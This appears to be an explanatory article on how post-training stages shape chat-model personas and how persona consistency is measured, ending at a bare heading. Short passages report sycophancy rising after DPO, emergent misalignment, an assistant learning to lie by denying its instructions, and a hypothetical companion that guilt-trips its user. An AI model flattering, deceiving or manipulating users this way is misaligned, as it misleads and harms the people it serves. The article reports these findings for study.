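# How post-training affects persona consistency in chat models

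## How a chat model gets its persona

A chat model's persona is the character it speaks as, defined by its identity, knowledge, traits, values and manner. The developers of ChatGPT and Claude designed each one's default persona as a courteous assistant that describes itself as an AI. The same models can also answer as a pirate, a historical figure or an invented friend when a user or an app asks for one. Persona consistency is the degree to which replies match the character and each other over time. It matters in roleplay and companion apps, where someone may talk to one character for months. It also matters for the default assistant, because what the assistant refuses and how honestly it answers are part of its character.

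Developers shape a chat model's persona mainly in post-training, which is all the training after the model has learned to predict text. Post-training has several stages, and each affects the persona differently.

### The base model and the assistant

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As Lambert explains in *Lecture 1* of his course on post-training, the model predicts the next token from the ones before it, and repeating that step produces a whole reply.

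A model at this stage, called a base model, has no character of its own. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* compares it to a supercharged autocomplete that continues a text in the manner of whoever seems to have written it. In a test the article describes, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was given 143 words of a piece that the author's colleague had published after the model's release. It correctly named the colleague but imitated his writing poorly. Base models do better with broad character types that appear often in their training data.

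A base model asked for the capital of France may continue with a question about the capital of Germany instead of answering, because lists of such questions are common on the internet. Researchers found that if they formatted the text as a script, with a line for a user and an empty line for an assistant, the most likely continuation was an answer. But the word "assistant" alone doesn't determine whether the character is chatty or curt, or what it will refuse to do.

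Post-training adds detail to the assistant persona and makes it the model's default. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) lists the processes that post-training may include: fine-tuning on curated conversations, reinforcement learning from reward models, and training against a written specification of the model's behaviour. A theory called the persona selection model also starts from the idea that post-training selects one character from many.

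A chat model's default persona is the assistant that responds when nobody has requested another character. An assigned persona is a character the model takes on because of an instruction, a description or role-specific training. For example, a companion app might have a main character called Hanne, a blunt 41-year-old ferry mechanic from Bergen. People who open the app talk to Hanne, while someone who messages the same model without instructions gets the assistant. Both personas run on the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so training meant for the assistant can also change how well the model plays Hanne.

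### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example replies. The classic account is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI turned the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, had them write replies that showed the behaviour it wanted, and fine-tuned the model on about 13,000 prompts. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but the text now consists of requests and good answers to them.

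Lambert's *Lecture 2* describes two details of this stage that affect persona. A chat template marks which parts of a conversation belong to the system, the user and the assistant. Developers also usually compute the training error on the assistant's tokens alone, so the model learns to write only the assistant's side. The system message holds background instructions, and Lambert's example describes a friendly chatbot who always answers like a pirate. An app would describe Hanne in the same place. How firmly the model sticks to her presumably depends on how many training conversations had a character in the system message, and on how closely the example replies stayed in character.

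SFT datasets have grown much larger since 2022. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), a fully open post-training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, used 939,344 prompts, including 24 "hardcoded" prompts with replies that the team wrote by hand, each repeated ten times in the mix.

### The reward model

Writing the perfect line for Hanne is hard, but choosing the better of two lines is much easier. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on that difference. People choose between replies, and a reward model learns to predict their choices by scoring each reply.

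Ouyang and colleagues showed their labelers between four and nine replies to a prompt and asked for a ranking. A ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairs. For the reward model they took a model that had been through SFT and replaced its last layer with one that outputs a single number. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model from 1952. For a prompt $x$ and two replies $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r$, it gives the probability that a judge prefers the first:

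$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two replies have equal scores, the reward model predicts that the judge is equally likely to prefer either one. A score difference of 1 means a predicted 73% chance that the judge will prefer the higher-scoring reply, and a difference of 2 means 88%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these predictions, so only the differences between scores matter. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the loss $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all the pairs. A pair that the model ranks correctly with a gap of 1 adds 0.31 to the loss, and a pair ranked incorrectly with the same gap adds 1.31.

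Human judges limit how well preference training can work. The labelers who produced the training data for InstructGPT agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The project's reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose data they were trained on with 72% accuracy, and the choices of new labelers with 70% accuracy.

The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* raises the deeper objection that preferences shift while people are labeling, depend on how the question is framed, and have many dimensions that the method reduces to one number. The last problem is the most serious for a persona. If one labeler likes warmth and another wants Hanne to stay blunt, both choices feed the same score, which doesn't record the reason for either. When Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rate finished replies, they asked whether each reply was inappropriate for a customer assistant, but not whether it fitted an assigned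 character.

### The RLHF objective

In the next step the reward model takes over from the labelers. The chat model writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring replies more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts here and no new human labels. The goal is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

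Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model it started from, normally the one that SFT produced. The objective is the reward minus a penalty for moving away from that starting model. In this second term, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) explains why the penalty is needed. A reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, and without a penalty the chat model can drift away from such text or collapse into a few high-scoring answers.

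The same paper states which model solves this problem exactly:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

RLHF reweights replies that the starting model could already produce. Suppose that the starting model, playing Hanne, gives a blunt reply 90% of the time and a gushing one 10% of the time, and that the reward model scores the gushing reply 2 points higher. With $\beta=1$, the ideal trained model gushes 45% of the time. With $\beta=0.5$, it does so 86% of the time. This change in Hanne's character is an unintended effect of a reward that generally favors warmth, and the weaker penalty (smaller $\beta$) makes it larger. Real training only approximates the formula, so the numbers illustrate the direction of the effect but are little guide to its size in any product.

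### Direct preference optimization

Training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it is expensive and often unstable. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the solution above also works backwards. Solve it for the reward, and the reward becomes $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that needs nothing but the chat model, its frozen copy and a set of pairs, where $y_w$ is the preferred reply and $y_l$ the rejected one:

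$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

In direct preference optimization (DPO), each update raises the probability of the preferred reply in a pair relative to the rejected one. Pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order get more weight.

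Without a reward model, the preference pairs are the only source of information about which replies are good, and they need not come from people. For *Olmo 3*, a later open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) built many of their pairs by taking the preferred reply from a strong model and the rejected one from a weak model. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), they made 125,000 pairs this way, with preferred replies from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and rejected replies from a 0.6-billion-parameter one.

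The same study measured sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO. The rate was lower when DPO used only pairs judged by GPT-4.1 than when it used the strong-against-weak pairs. This is one trait in one small model, but it shows that a stage of general training can shift the default persona, and that the size of the shift depended on where the pairs came from. A blunt character like Hanne seems especially vulnerable to this kind of shift.

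### Verifiable rewards and distillation

Many recent pipelines end with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which Lambert and colleagues named in Tülu 3. A program checks the model's answer, for instance against the known solution of a maths problem or an instruction to write exactly three paragraphs. *DéjàQ* (2026) gives the objective, which has the same form as in RLHF, a reward minus the KL penalty, except that the reward is either 0 or 1.

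This kind of checker does not measure tone, so any change to the persona during RLVR is a side effect, which the penalty limits. Traits from earlier stages can therefore persist, as the raised sycophancy in Olmo 3 did. The distinction between RLVR and RLHF is also becoming less clear, since Ettinger and colleagues included general chat and prompts without a checkable answer in the reinforcement learning of their reasoning model.

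Distillation trains a student model on the outputs or scores of a teacher model. It can be used at any stage, as in the Olmo 3 pairs, and is routine in SFT. Lambert and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write new replies for sets of prompts that had none or had only replies from a weaker model. They also removed replies that contained information about models or their developers. This matters for persona because a student that copies a teacher's statement about its developer acquires the wrong identity. Such statements are simple to filter out, but the teacher's manner is harder to remove because it runs through every sentence.

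Some developers add character training, which applies these same methods to the assistant's traits and manner.

### Where a companion's persona comes from

Unlike the methods above, retrieval augmentation changes the prompt, not the weights. Companion products depend on it because a model has no memory between conversations. According to Lambert's course, the model receives the whole history of a chat as one long sequence of tokens. Anything outside that sequence, such as a conversation from last month, affects the reply only if software adds it.

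Suppose a user asks Hanne how her brother is. The software searches its store for related passages, finds a line saying that Ola has moved to Ålesund, and copies it into the prompt, which the model uses to write a reply. If the search misses the line, the model may fluently invent a different brother. This kind of retrieval supplies facts and can also supply samples of how Hanne talks, but whether the model adopts her style from a few samples depends on its training.

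A companion's persona is thus a product of several layers, and different people control them.

| Layer | What it contributes to Hanne | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | General manner, skill at playing roles, habits of refusal | A new training run or a new model |
| System prompt | The instruction to answer as Hanne, and the app's rules | An edit by the app's developer |
| Character file | Her age, job, brother and way of talking | An edit by whoever created her |
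| Stored memories | What the user has told her and what she has said | Every conversation |
| Filters | Blocked or replaced messages | New rules from the operator |

Products rely on different layers. ChinaTalk's *Chinese Labs' Latest Product?* reports that the Chinese company MiniMax released a model built specifically for roleplay, MiniMax-M2-her, in January 2026, and that serious hobbyists fine-tune open models to suit their fictional worlds. Lighter methods use written instructions. ChatGPT users can type their own into their settings, and a DeepSeek researcher published roleplay instructions for the company's V4 model in April 2026. In *Lecture 13*, Lambert ranks the methods by effect and effort. Prompting ranks lowest because it goes surprisingly far but isn't stable. Steering, which alters the model's internal activations while it runs, ranks in the middle, and training ranks highest.

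Instructions in different layers can also conflict. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public document on intended behaviour, ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then the app developer's instructions, then the user's. Quoted text has no authority by default. Hanne's description in a developer's message therefore outranks a user's request to change her, while a memory pasted in as a quotation can inform the reply, but the model doesn't have to follow instructions in it. A given model may not fully follow the spec.

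If a real product's persona suddenly becomes prim, the cause may be a retrained model, a rewritten system prompt, a lost memory or a stricter filter, and users cannot tell which from the reply. Attributing the change to post-training requires an experiment that varies only the post-training and holds the system prompt, memory and filter fixed.

### How a persona fails

Persona fidelity is how well a model's replies fit the description of its persona, and persona drift is the loss of that fit during a conversation. ChinaTalk quotes an example from MiniMax about a *tsundere*, a stock anime character who hides affection behind hostility. If the user asks whether she likes them, she might snap or sulk in many acceptable ways, but plainly declaring her affection would be out of character. MiniMax concluded that bad replies are easier to identify objectively than good ones. That seems right for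 a case this clear, but it is less obvious for Hanne when her user is grieving, since a blunt woman may soften and still be herself.

Replies can also contradict each other. For example, Hanne, a companion character, might mention her sibling Ola on Monday and say on Thursday that she is an only child. Detecting the contradiction requires comparing the two replies, because each one fits the character's description if the description never mentions siblings. Many facts about a companion first come up in conversation, and they stay consistent only if the product stores and retrieves them.

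The character may also change because the provider replaces or retrains the model behind it, which disrupts continuity across versions. The best-known case involves a default persona. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT overnight. According to Lambert, the protests were strong enough that the company restored it for paying users within about a day. A second attempt to retire it, in February 2026, set off more protests. An assigned persona can be lost in the same way. Even if the app copies Hanne's file and memories to the new model word for word, she may still know all about Ola but no longer sound the same.

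## How persona consistency is measured

Researchers measure persona consistency by comparing many of a model's replies with the character's description and with each other. Few can pay people to read thousands of conversations, so most use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's replies.

### Three scores for one conversation

In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) wanted models that could stand in for people in research, so they had models play a therapy patient, a student and a chat partner. They defined three scores. In the formulas below, $J(x,y)$ is 1 if the judge rates $y$ as consistent with $x$ and 0 otherwise.

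Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of a character's $T$ replies that fit its description $P$:

$$C_{\text{prompt-to-line}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}J(P,r_t)$$

The judge sees each reply alone, without the conversation around it.

Line-to-line consistency is the share of replies, from the second one on, that contradict none of the character's earlier replies:

$$C_{\text{line-to-line}}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\min_{i<t}J(r_i,r_t)$$

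The score is the minimum across comparisons with earlier replies, so a reply that conflicts with any of them counts as 0. For this metric, the judge's input includes the conversation but not the persona description.

For question-and-answer consistency, the judge writes five multiple-choice questions about the description. The model answers them in character at each turn $t$, and the score is the share of its answers $\hat a_{t,k}$ that match the correct answers $a_k$, with $K=5$:

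$$C_{\text{Q\&A}}=\frac{1}{TK}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K}J(a_k,\hat a_{t,k})$$

The prompt for these questions repeats the description, so a model could answer all five correctly even if its character contradicts the description in the conversation.

Suppose Hanne, the ferry mechanic from Bergen, talks about the ferries in her first two replies. In the third she says she repairs trains in Oslo, and she keeps to that story in the fourth and fifth. Two of the five replies fit the description, so prompt-to-line consistency is 2/5. Three of the four replies after the first conflict with it, so line-to-line consistency is 1/4. A cruder check that compared each reply only with the one before it would give 3/4, because only the third reply conflicts with the previous one.

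| What Hanne says in five replies | Prompt-to-line | Line-to-line |
|---|---|---|
| Ferries in Bergen twice, then trains in Oslo three times | 2/5 | 1/4 |
| Trains in Oslo all five times | 0 | 1 |
| Mentions a brother in the first reply and calls herself an only child in the fourth (the description never mentions siblings) | 1 | 3/4 |

A companion chatbot that gets its persona wrong from the start and sticks to the same story has perfect line-to-line consistency. Abdulhai and colleagues found that as conversations with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B grew longer, prompt-to-line consistency gradually fell while line-to-line consistency rose. They think this happened because out-of-character replies generally agree with each other, and they concluded that line-to-line consistency is the less reliable measure on its own.

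One of their published conversations resembles the case in the first row of the table. The description of Deborah, a community worker, says she has lived in West Virginia all her life. Her conversation partner praises the parks of Duluth, and from her third reply on, Deborah repeats the partner's sentence as if it were her own. Her prompt-to-line score is 0.4. But her first two replies never mention where she lives, so comparing her replies with each other probably wouldn't reveal a problem.

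Prompt-to-line consistency can also miss contradictions, because the judge evaluates each line in isolation. In one example, a persona named Ethan is described as working at a Wisconsin brewery, but he introduces himself as a search-and-rescue worker from the Pacific Northwest. The judge marks this as a contradiction, but passes a later line about his five years with the same rescue organisation because it sounds like someone who cares about the environment. For a companion, whose facts often first come up in conversation, it seems best to use both scores and show the judge the earlier replies.

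### Questionnaires and behaviour

A wrong home town is easy to spot, but a trait such as bluntness shows only across many replies. Psychologists measure traits with questionnaires, and researchers have given the same questionnaires to models, often the Big Five inventory, which covers openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Other researchers interview the character to get closer to its behaviour. An interviewer might ask Hanne what she does when a colleague breaks a pump, instead of asking her to rate her considerateness from 1 to 5.

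A model's answers about its persona are useful only if it also behaves that way in other tasks. In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) compared how models behaved in five kinds of task. They gave five open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, personas defined by happiness, occupation, personality or political stance. Each model filled in questionnaires, wrote essays and social media posts, answered single questions, and held short chats. GPT-4o then labelled the traits that appeared in the free text.

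They measured consistency as the entropy of those labels, which is low when the same label keeps appearing:

$$H=-\frac{\sum_{x\in X}P(x)\log P(x)}{\log |X|}$$

$X$ is the set of possible labels and $P(x)$ is the share of responses with label $x$. If a happy persona sounds happy in all ten of its responses, the entropy is 0. If it sounds happy in nine, the entropy is 0.47, and if it sounds happy in five, the entropy is 1. Neutral responses count as random guesses. A happy persona that always sounded sad would also have an entropy of 0, so the study separately reported which trait appeared.

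Personas were most consistent in questionnaires, essays and social media posts, and less consistent in chat. Consistency scores on different tasks were mostly weakly correlated, so a persona that is stable on a questionnaire may not be stable in conversation. In the chat tasks, the models were not significantly more consistent on their assigned traits than on traits nobody had mentioned.

That result is discouraging for companion apps, where everything happens in chat, but part of it has a harmless explanation. Reusens and colleagues opened the chats with questions about subjects such as music, which give a conservative or economist persona little chance to show its views or expertise. The chats were also only two replies long. The study compared how stable the personas were on each task, but didn't check whether a particular questionnaire answer predicted a particular action. The result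 is a good reason not to rely on questionnaires in place of testing conversations, but it doesn't prove that the answers are meaningless.

In the same experiments, the models tended to sound happy, agreeable and conscientious unless told otherwise, and they had trouble playing antagonistic or careless characters. A model given a warm persona can therefore score well even if it ignores its instructions. A character who differs from the default, like blunt Hanne, is a better test.

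### Drift as distance between texts

Drift can also be measured without a judge. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, asked a character about its concerns, emotions and motivations before a conversation, and repeated the questions as it went on. If $E$ is the embedding, $A^{(0)}$ the first answer and $A^{(t)}$ the answer at turn $t$, then

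$$\text{Drift}^{(t)}=1-\cos\!\big(E(A^{(0)}),E(A^{(t)})\big)$$

Drift is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The study used this measure to compare two ways of putting the conversation history into the prompt. One was a standard transcript, and the other marked each past line as the character's own or its partner's. When GPT-4o-mini played both speakers, marking the lines reduced drift in the answers about emotion by 0.042. The difference was statistically significant, but it is hard to tell from the number alone whether a user would notice.

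This measure shares a weakness with line-to-line consistency. It compares later answers with the character's own first answer, so a character that is wrong from the beginning and stays wrong shows no drift. It also cannot distinguish a fault from a reasonable change. If an anxious character calms down after good advice, her answers about her emotions should change.

Embeddings reflect the topic of a text as well as the personality behind it. In another test, Luo and Laban took each conversation, found the one with the most similar embedding, and checked whether it came from the same persona. When GPT-4o-mini played the character, the personas matched 96% of the time with GPT-4o-mini as the conversation partner, but only 50% of the time with DeepSeek-V3.2. Since each persona came with an occupation and a problem to discuss, the matches may reflect topic as much as character. The gap between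 partners also means that a consistency score depends on the partner, so a model that looks stable with one may not be stable with another.

### How well judges agree with people

Abdulhai and colleagues checked their judge, Llama 3.1 70B, against thirty people who rated replies from 1 to 6, counting ratings of 4 and above as consistent. On average, the judge agreed with people about 80% of the time, and people agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The paper's text gives lower averages (77% and 69%) than its tables, but in both, the judge agreed with people more often than people agreed with each other. People disagreed about roughly a quarter of the cases, so their ratings don't provide a precise standard for the judge to match.

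Agreement also varied by score, with 90% to 94% for line-to-line consistency, 75% to 90% for prompt-to-line consistency, and 50% to 78% for the question-and-answer score. The judge did best on line-to-line consistency, which its designers trust less. It was good at noticing contradictions, but a model can play the wrong character without contradicting itself.

Some of the judge's mistakes are answers that contradict its own explanations. It was supposed to answer YES if a reply contradicted the description. In one published example, a student who likes to connect ideas across subjects asks how Zeus relates to Greek tragedy. The judge's explanation was that the question fits the student's learning style, but its answer was YES. It made this mistake on three of the five replies, so the conversation scored 0.4. Going by the judge's explanations, the score should have been 1.

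Reusens and colleagues labelled 100 examples by hand and compared their labels with GPT-4o's, finding a Cohen's kappa of 0.68. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A kappa of 0.68 is respectable for a judgment about personality, but there could still be enough errors to matter when failures are rare.

Luo and Laban had that problem when measuring echoing, in which a character takes on its partner's role or way of speaking, as Deborah did. When the conversation history was marked by speaker, human annotators found no echoing in any pairing of models, but the judge, Qwen-max, still flagged between 3% and 24% of the conversations. With ordinary transcripts, where echoing was often common, the judge's rates were closer to the human ones. For conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, it flagged 76% and people flagged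 82%. A judge like this can tell a bad method from a much better one, but people need to confirm a low failure rate.

### Whether judges recognise personality

A judge that spots factual errors may still be poor at recognising character. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*, using replies written to express one Big Five trait. On their easy set, the judge had to tell whether a reply suited a trait or its opposite, such as high or low openness. GPT-5.4 got 97% right, and people got 98%.

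The hard set used different traits that can produce similar replies. In one example, a friend congratulates Eesha on finishing her book. The reply written for high agreeableness thanks him for his selflessness and kindness. The reply written for high extraversion also thanks him, then invites him out for dinner and drinks. Each group contained one correct match and two wrong ones, and the judge succeeded only if it scored the correct match above both. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 44.6% of groups when asked directly and in 46.6% when prompted to consider several aspects of the reply first. Random scores without ties would put the correct match first in a third of groups. People succeeded 75% of the time on a sample of 50 groups.

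Li and colleagues proposed PRISM, which replaces the single verdict with separate judgments of what the reply is trying to do, how the speaker treats the other person, and how the speaker uses language. For each, a model labels the reply as fitting the persona, unclear, or not fitting. PRISM then averages the three probabilities the model gives to "fits". If Hanne's reply gets 0.5, 0.9 and 0.7, its score is 0.7, and the lowest number suggests where to look for the problem. With the open model Qwen2.5, PRISM succeeded in 68.2% of the hard groups, compared with 36.5% when the same model gave a single rating.

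The comparison with GPT-5.4 overstates PRISM's advantage because of how it treated ties. GPT-5.4 gave whole-number ratings from 1 to 5, which often tie, and a tie counted as a failure. PRISM's probabilities rarely tie. When the researchers compared the correct match with one wrong match at a time and counted a tie as half a success, GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% and PRISM 80.9%. On a third measure, which compares correct and wrong matches across all groups, GPT-5.4 was slightly ahead. PRISM also needs access to a model's internal probabilities, which many commercial providers don't offer.

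People scored 90.5% on the one-at-a-time comparison, so both methods still did much worse than people. But the hard set's answers are debatable. An agreeable woman might well take a friend to dinner, and the benchmark marks that reply wrong only because its writer meant it to show extraversion. Current judges seem to recognise opposite traits well but confuse similar ones. They would probably notice if Hanne became gushing, but might miss a change from blunt to gloomy.

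### What a high score leaves out

A conversation can get a high consistency score and still be poor. Abdulhai and colleagues gave a perfect prompt-to-line score to one in which Anaís, a social work student, says in reply after reply that food brings people together. Her replies never contradict her description, but they are tedious. The researchers also noticed that Llama 3.1 8B got lower scores than Mistral 7B because its dialogue was more varied.

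The scores also measure consistency against a fixed persona. It is unrealistic for a simulated patient to recover from depression after one kind remark or never to change at all, and the researchers acknowledge that their method may penalise justified changes. This matters more when a score is used for training, as prompt-to-line consistency was in the same study, because the model then learns the judge's preferences and mistakes.

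Consistency is separate from safety. Abdulhai et al. and Reusens et al. both warn against treating a consistent model as an ethical one. For example, a companion chatbot with a possessive persona can get a perfect consistency score by making the user feel guilty every time she says goodnight. If she mentions suicide and it breaks character to tell her where to get help, its score goes down.

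## What theory predicts about rewards and personas

Rewarding a model only for correct answers to maths problems can still change how a character talks, because some ways of talking lead to correct answers more often than others. The size of that effect follows from the ideal solution of the RLHF objective, in which the trained model reweights the starting model's replies by $\exp(r/\beta)$. *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) works out what this means for style when the reward is verifiable.

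### A reward that checks only the answer

When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ is $e^{1/\beta}$ for every correct reply and 1 for every wrong one. Rescaling then makes the probabilities add up to 1 again.

To get from replies to styles, Oh and colleagues split each reply into a style $s$, which covers tone, vocabulary, formatting and staying in character, and the reasoning that produces the answer. The starting model picks a style and then reasons in it. Let $\mu(s,x)$ be the chance that it solves problem $x$ when it writes in style $s$. A share $\mu$ of the replies in that style gets the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ and the rest get the factor 1, so the average is $e^{1/\beta}\mu+(1-\mu)$. Rearranged, this gives each style's share after training, where $c$ stands for the problem together with any persona prompt:

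$$\pi^{*}(s\mid c)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(s\mid c)\,\big[1+(e^{1/\beta}-1)\,\mu(s,x)\big]$$

Suppose a user asks Hanne, the ferry mechanic, for help with algebra homework. Her persona prompt makes the starting model answer in her voice 90% of the time and like a plain tutor 10% of the time. The model solves the problem in 20% of the replies in her voice and in 80% of the plain ones. With $\beta=0.2$, $e^{1/\beta}$ is about 148, so training multiplies the share of Hanne's style by 30.5 and the share of the plain style by 118.9, before rescaling them to add up to 100%. This gives relative weights of 27.4 and 11.9, so Hanne's share falls from 90% to about 70%.

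Weakening the penalty further hardly changes Hanne's share. As $\beta$ approaches 0, her share approaches 69%, which is her share of the starting model's correct replies. A style disappears only if it almost never leads to a correct answer. The table keeps the plain style at 80% correct and varies how often Hanne's style is correct.

| Correct answers in Hanne's style | Her share at $\beta=1$ | At $\beta=0.2$ | As $\beta$ approaches 0 |
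|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 20% | 84% | 70% | 69% |
| 1% | 79% | 16% | 10% |
| 0% | 79% | 7% | 0% |

If a reward model consistently prefers gushing replies, there is no such floor, and a weak enough penalty lets nearly all the blunt replies disappear. The formula therefore gives some reason to expect verifiable rewards to change a character less than preference rewards do, at least when the character can do the task.

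### Why accuracy becomes stable

The same reweighting predicts how often the trained model is right. If the starting model solves a problem with probability $\mu_p$ under persona $p$, the trained model solves it with probability

$$\alpha(\mu_p,\beta)=\frac{e^{1/\beta}\mu_p}{e^{1/\beta}\mu_p+1-\mu_p}$$

This is the first part of Proposition 1 in the paper by Oh and colleagues. Under Hanne's prompt, the starting model is right 26% of the time (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), and the trained model is right 98% at $\beta=0.2$. Under a second prompt, which asks for a tutor and reverses the 0.9 and 0.1 shares, training raises accuracy from 74% to 99.8%.

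Oh and colleagues summarise such gaps with a persona stability score, the accuracy under the worst persona divided by the accuracy under the best. Here the score rises from 0.35 to 0.98. The rest of Proposition 1 shows that the score cannot fall in general, because $\alpha/\mu$ decreases as $\mu$ grows, so the weakest persona gains proportionally most. The score approaches 1 as $\beta$ approaches 0, provided no persona starts with zero accuracy.

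A high stability score isn't evidence that the model kept the character, because a model that ignored persona prompts altogether would also score close to 1. But the theory doesn't require the model to ignore them. In the example, 97% of the replies in Hanne's style are correct after training, so most of the improvement comes from better answers in that style rather than from abandoning it.

The proposition applies to training that includes persona prompts with the problems. Ordinary RLVR trains on the problems alone, which adjusts the styles the model uses by default. A persona prompt can later push the model into styles that training hardly touched, and the formula guarantees nothing about those. For this reason Oh and colleagues mixed personas into the training, and they report that persona fidelity rose above the starting model's level. The formula alone doesn't explain that rise, because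 it predicts that an in-character style will become more common only if that style solves more problems than the alternatives.

### Whether style and reasoning separate

Proposition 1 assumes only a reward of 0 or 1 and the ideal solution. The formula for styles also assumes that a persona affects reasoning only through style. Oh and colleagues call this a modelling assumption and acknowledge that the two may be entangled in real models.

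For some characters, a correct answer is a lapse in consistency, because knowledge is part of a persona. One evaluation includes a kindergartener, and a model playing that character faithfully would get algebra wrong.

Hanne could have the same problem. The starting model may fail in her voice because her short sentences leave no room for the intermediate steps, in which case training can produce replies that are both correct and recognisably hers. Or it may fail because it plays her as a ferry mechanic who has forgotten her algebra. The 97% of correct replies "in her style" would then portray a woman who has suddenly become good at algebra. The formula gives 70% in both cases, but it underestimates the damage in the second.

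Real training also falls short of the ideal solution. Oh and colleagues sampled eight replies per problem. If 90% of replies are in Hanne's style and 1% of those are correct, about 93% of groups of eight contain no correct reply in her style for training to reinforce. Rare but good in-character answers may therefore disappear sooner than the table suggests.

### The persona selection model

The reweighting formula treats each prompt separately. No checker scores Hanne's reply when a user asks about her brother, so the formula does not predict that this reply will change. But training on maths can still alter it, because the same model weights produce both the reply and the maths answers. Predicting this side effect requires a theory of how training generalises.

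In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe a theory that they credit largely to earlier writers. In this theory, a language model learns to simulate many characters while learning to predict text, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the product behaves. The Assistant is like a character in a story, with the language model as its author.

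On this account, training examples are evidence about who is speaking. A developer can predict the effect of rewarding a reply by asking what sort of character would give it. Training should make the Assistant more like that character, including in ways that no example showed. For example, after researchers trained one model to use archaic names for birds, it also gave the number of US states as 38, as if it were the nineteenth century. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which training a model to write insecure code makes it produce hostile replies in unrelated conversations.

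The theory also predicts that training on replies that look equally safe can have different effects. Suppose a developer wants the assistant to keep its system prompt secret. Training it to deny knowing of any instructions rewards a lie, so the assistant should become more willing to lie elsewhere. Training it to say that it can't share them should avoid this. Marks and colleagues similarly argue that an assistant trained to deny having emotions may learn to be a character who hides them.

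What a reply suggests about the assistant depends on the context. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying, which produces a bully, and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which produces a better actor. By the same reasoning, a developer who trains on Hanne's blunt lines should keep the system message that asks for Hanne, so that the lines suggest an assistant that plays roles well rather than one that is curt itself.

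These explanations mostly came after the results, so they are limited evidence for the theory. Several kinds of character might write insecure code, and it is easy to choose the right one after seeing the outcome. For a fair test, researchers have to name the character before the training run. Researchers can also use the theory to explain behaviour that doesn't resemble any character. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that the sum was correct, said it was incorrect, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues' best guess is that the language model was portraying an Assistant with contradictory traits and did it badly. That may be right, but if researchers can explain every lapse this way, no lapse can be evidence against the theory.

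The theory is mainly about the Assistant and makes no clear prediction about assigned characters. One experiment suggests that the Assistant's traits can carry over into text by other speakers. Marks and colleagues wrote a user message in which a coin flip decides between a harmless probability question and a request for help poisoning a city's water, and cut it off before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads", the harmless option, 88% of the time and with "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, the model consistently favoured the outcome the Assistant would prefer, while its base model typically gave both outcomes about equal odds. The Assistant's preferences shaped the text even though the user was the speaker, so they can presumably shape the lines of an assigned character such as Hanne too.

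### Behaviour that belongs to no character

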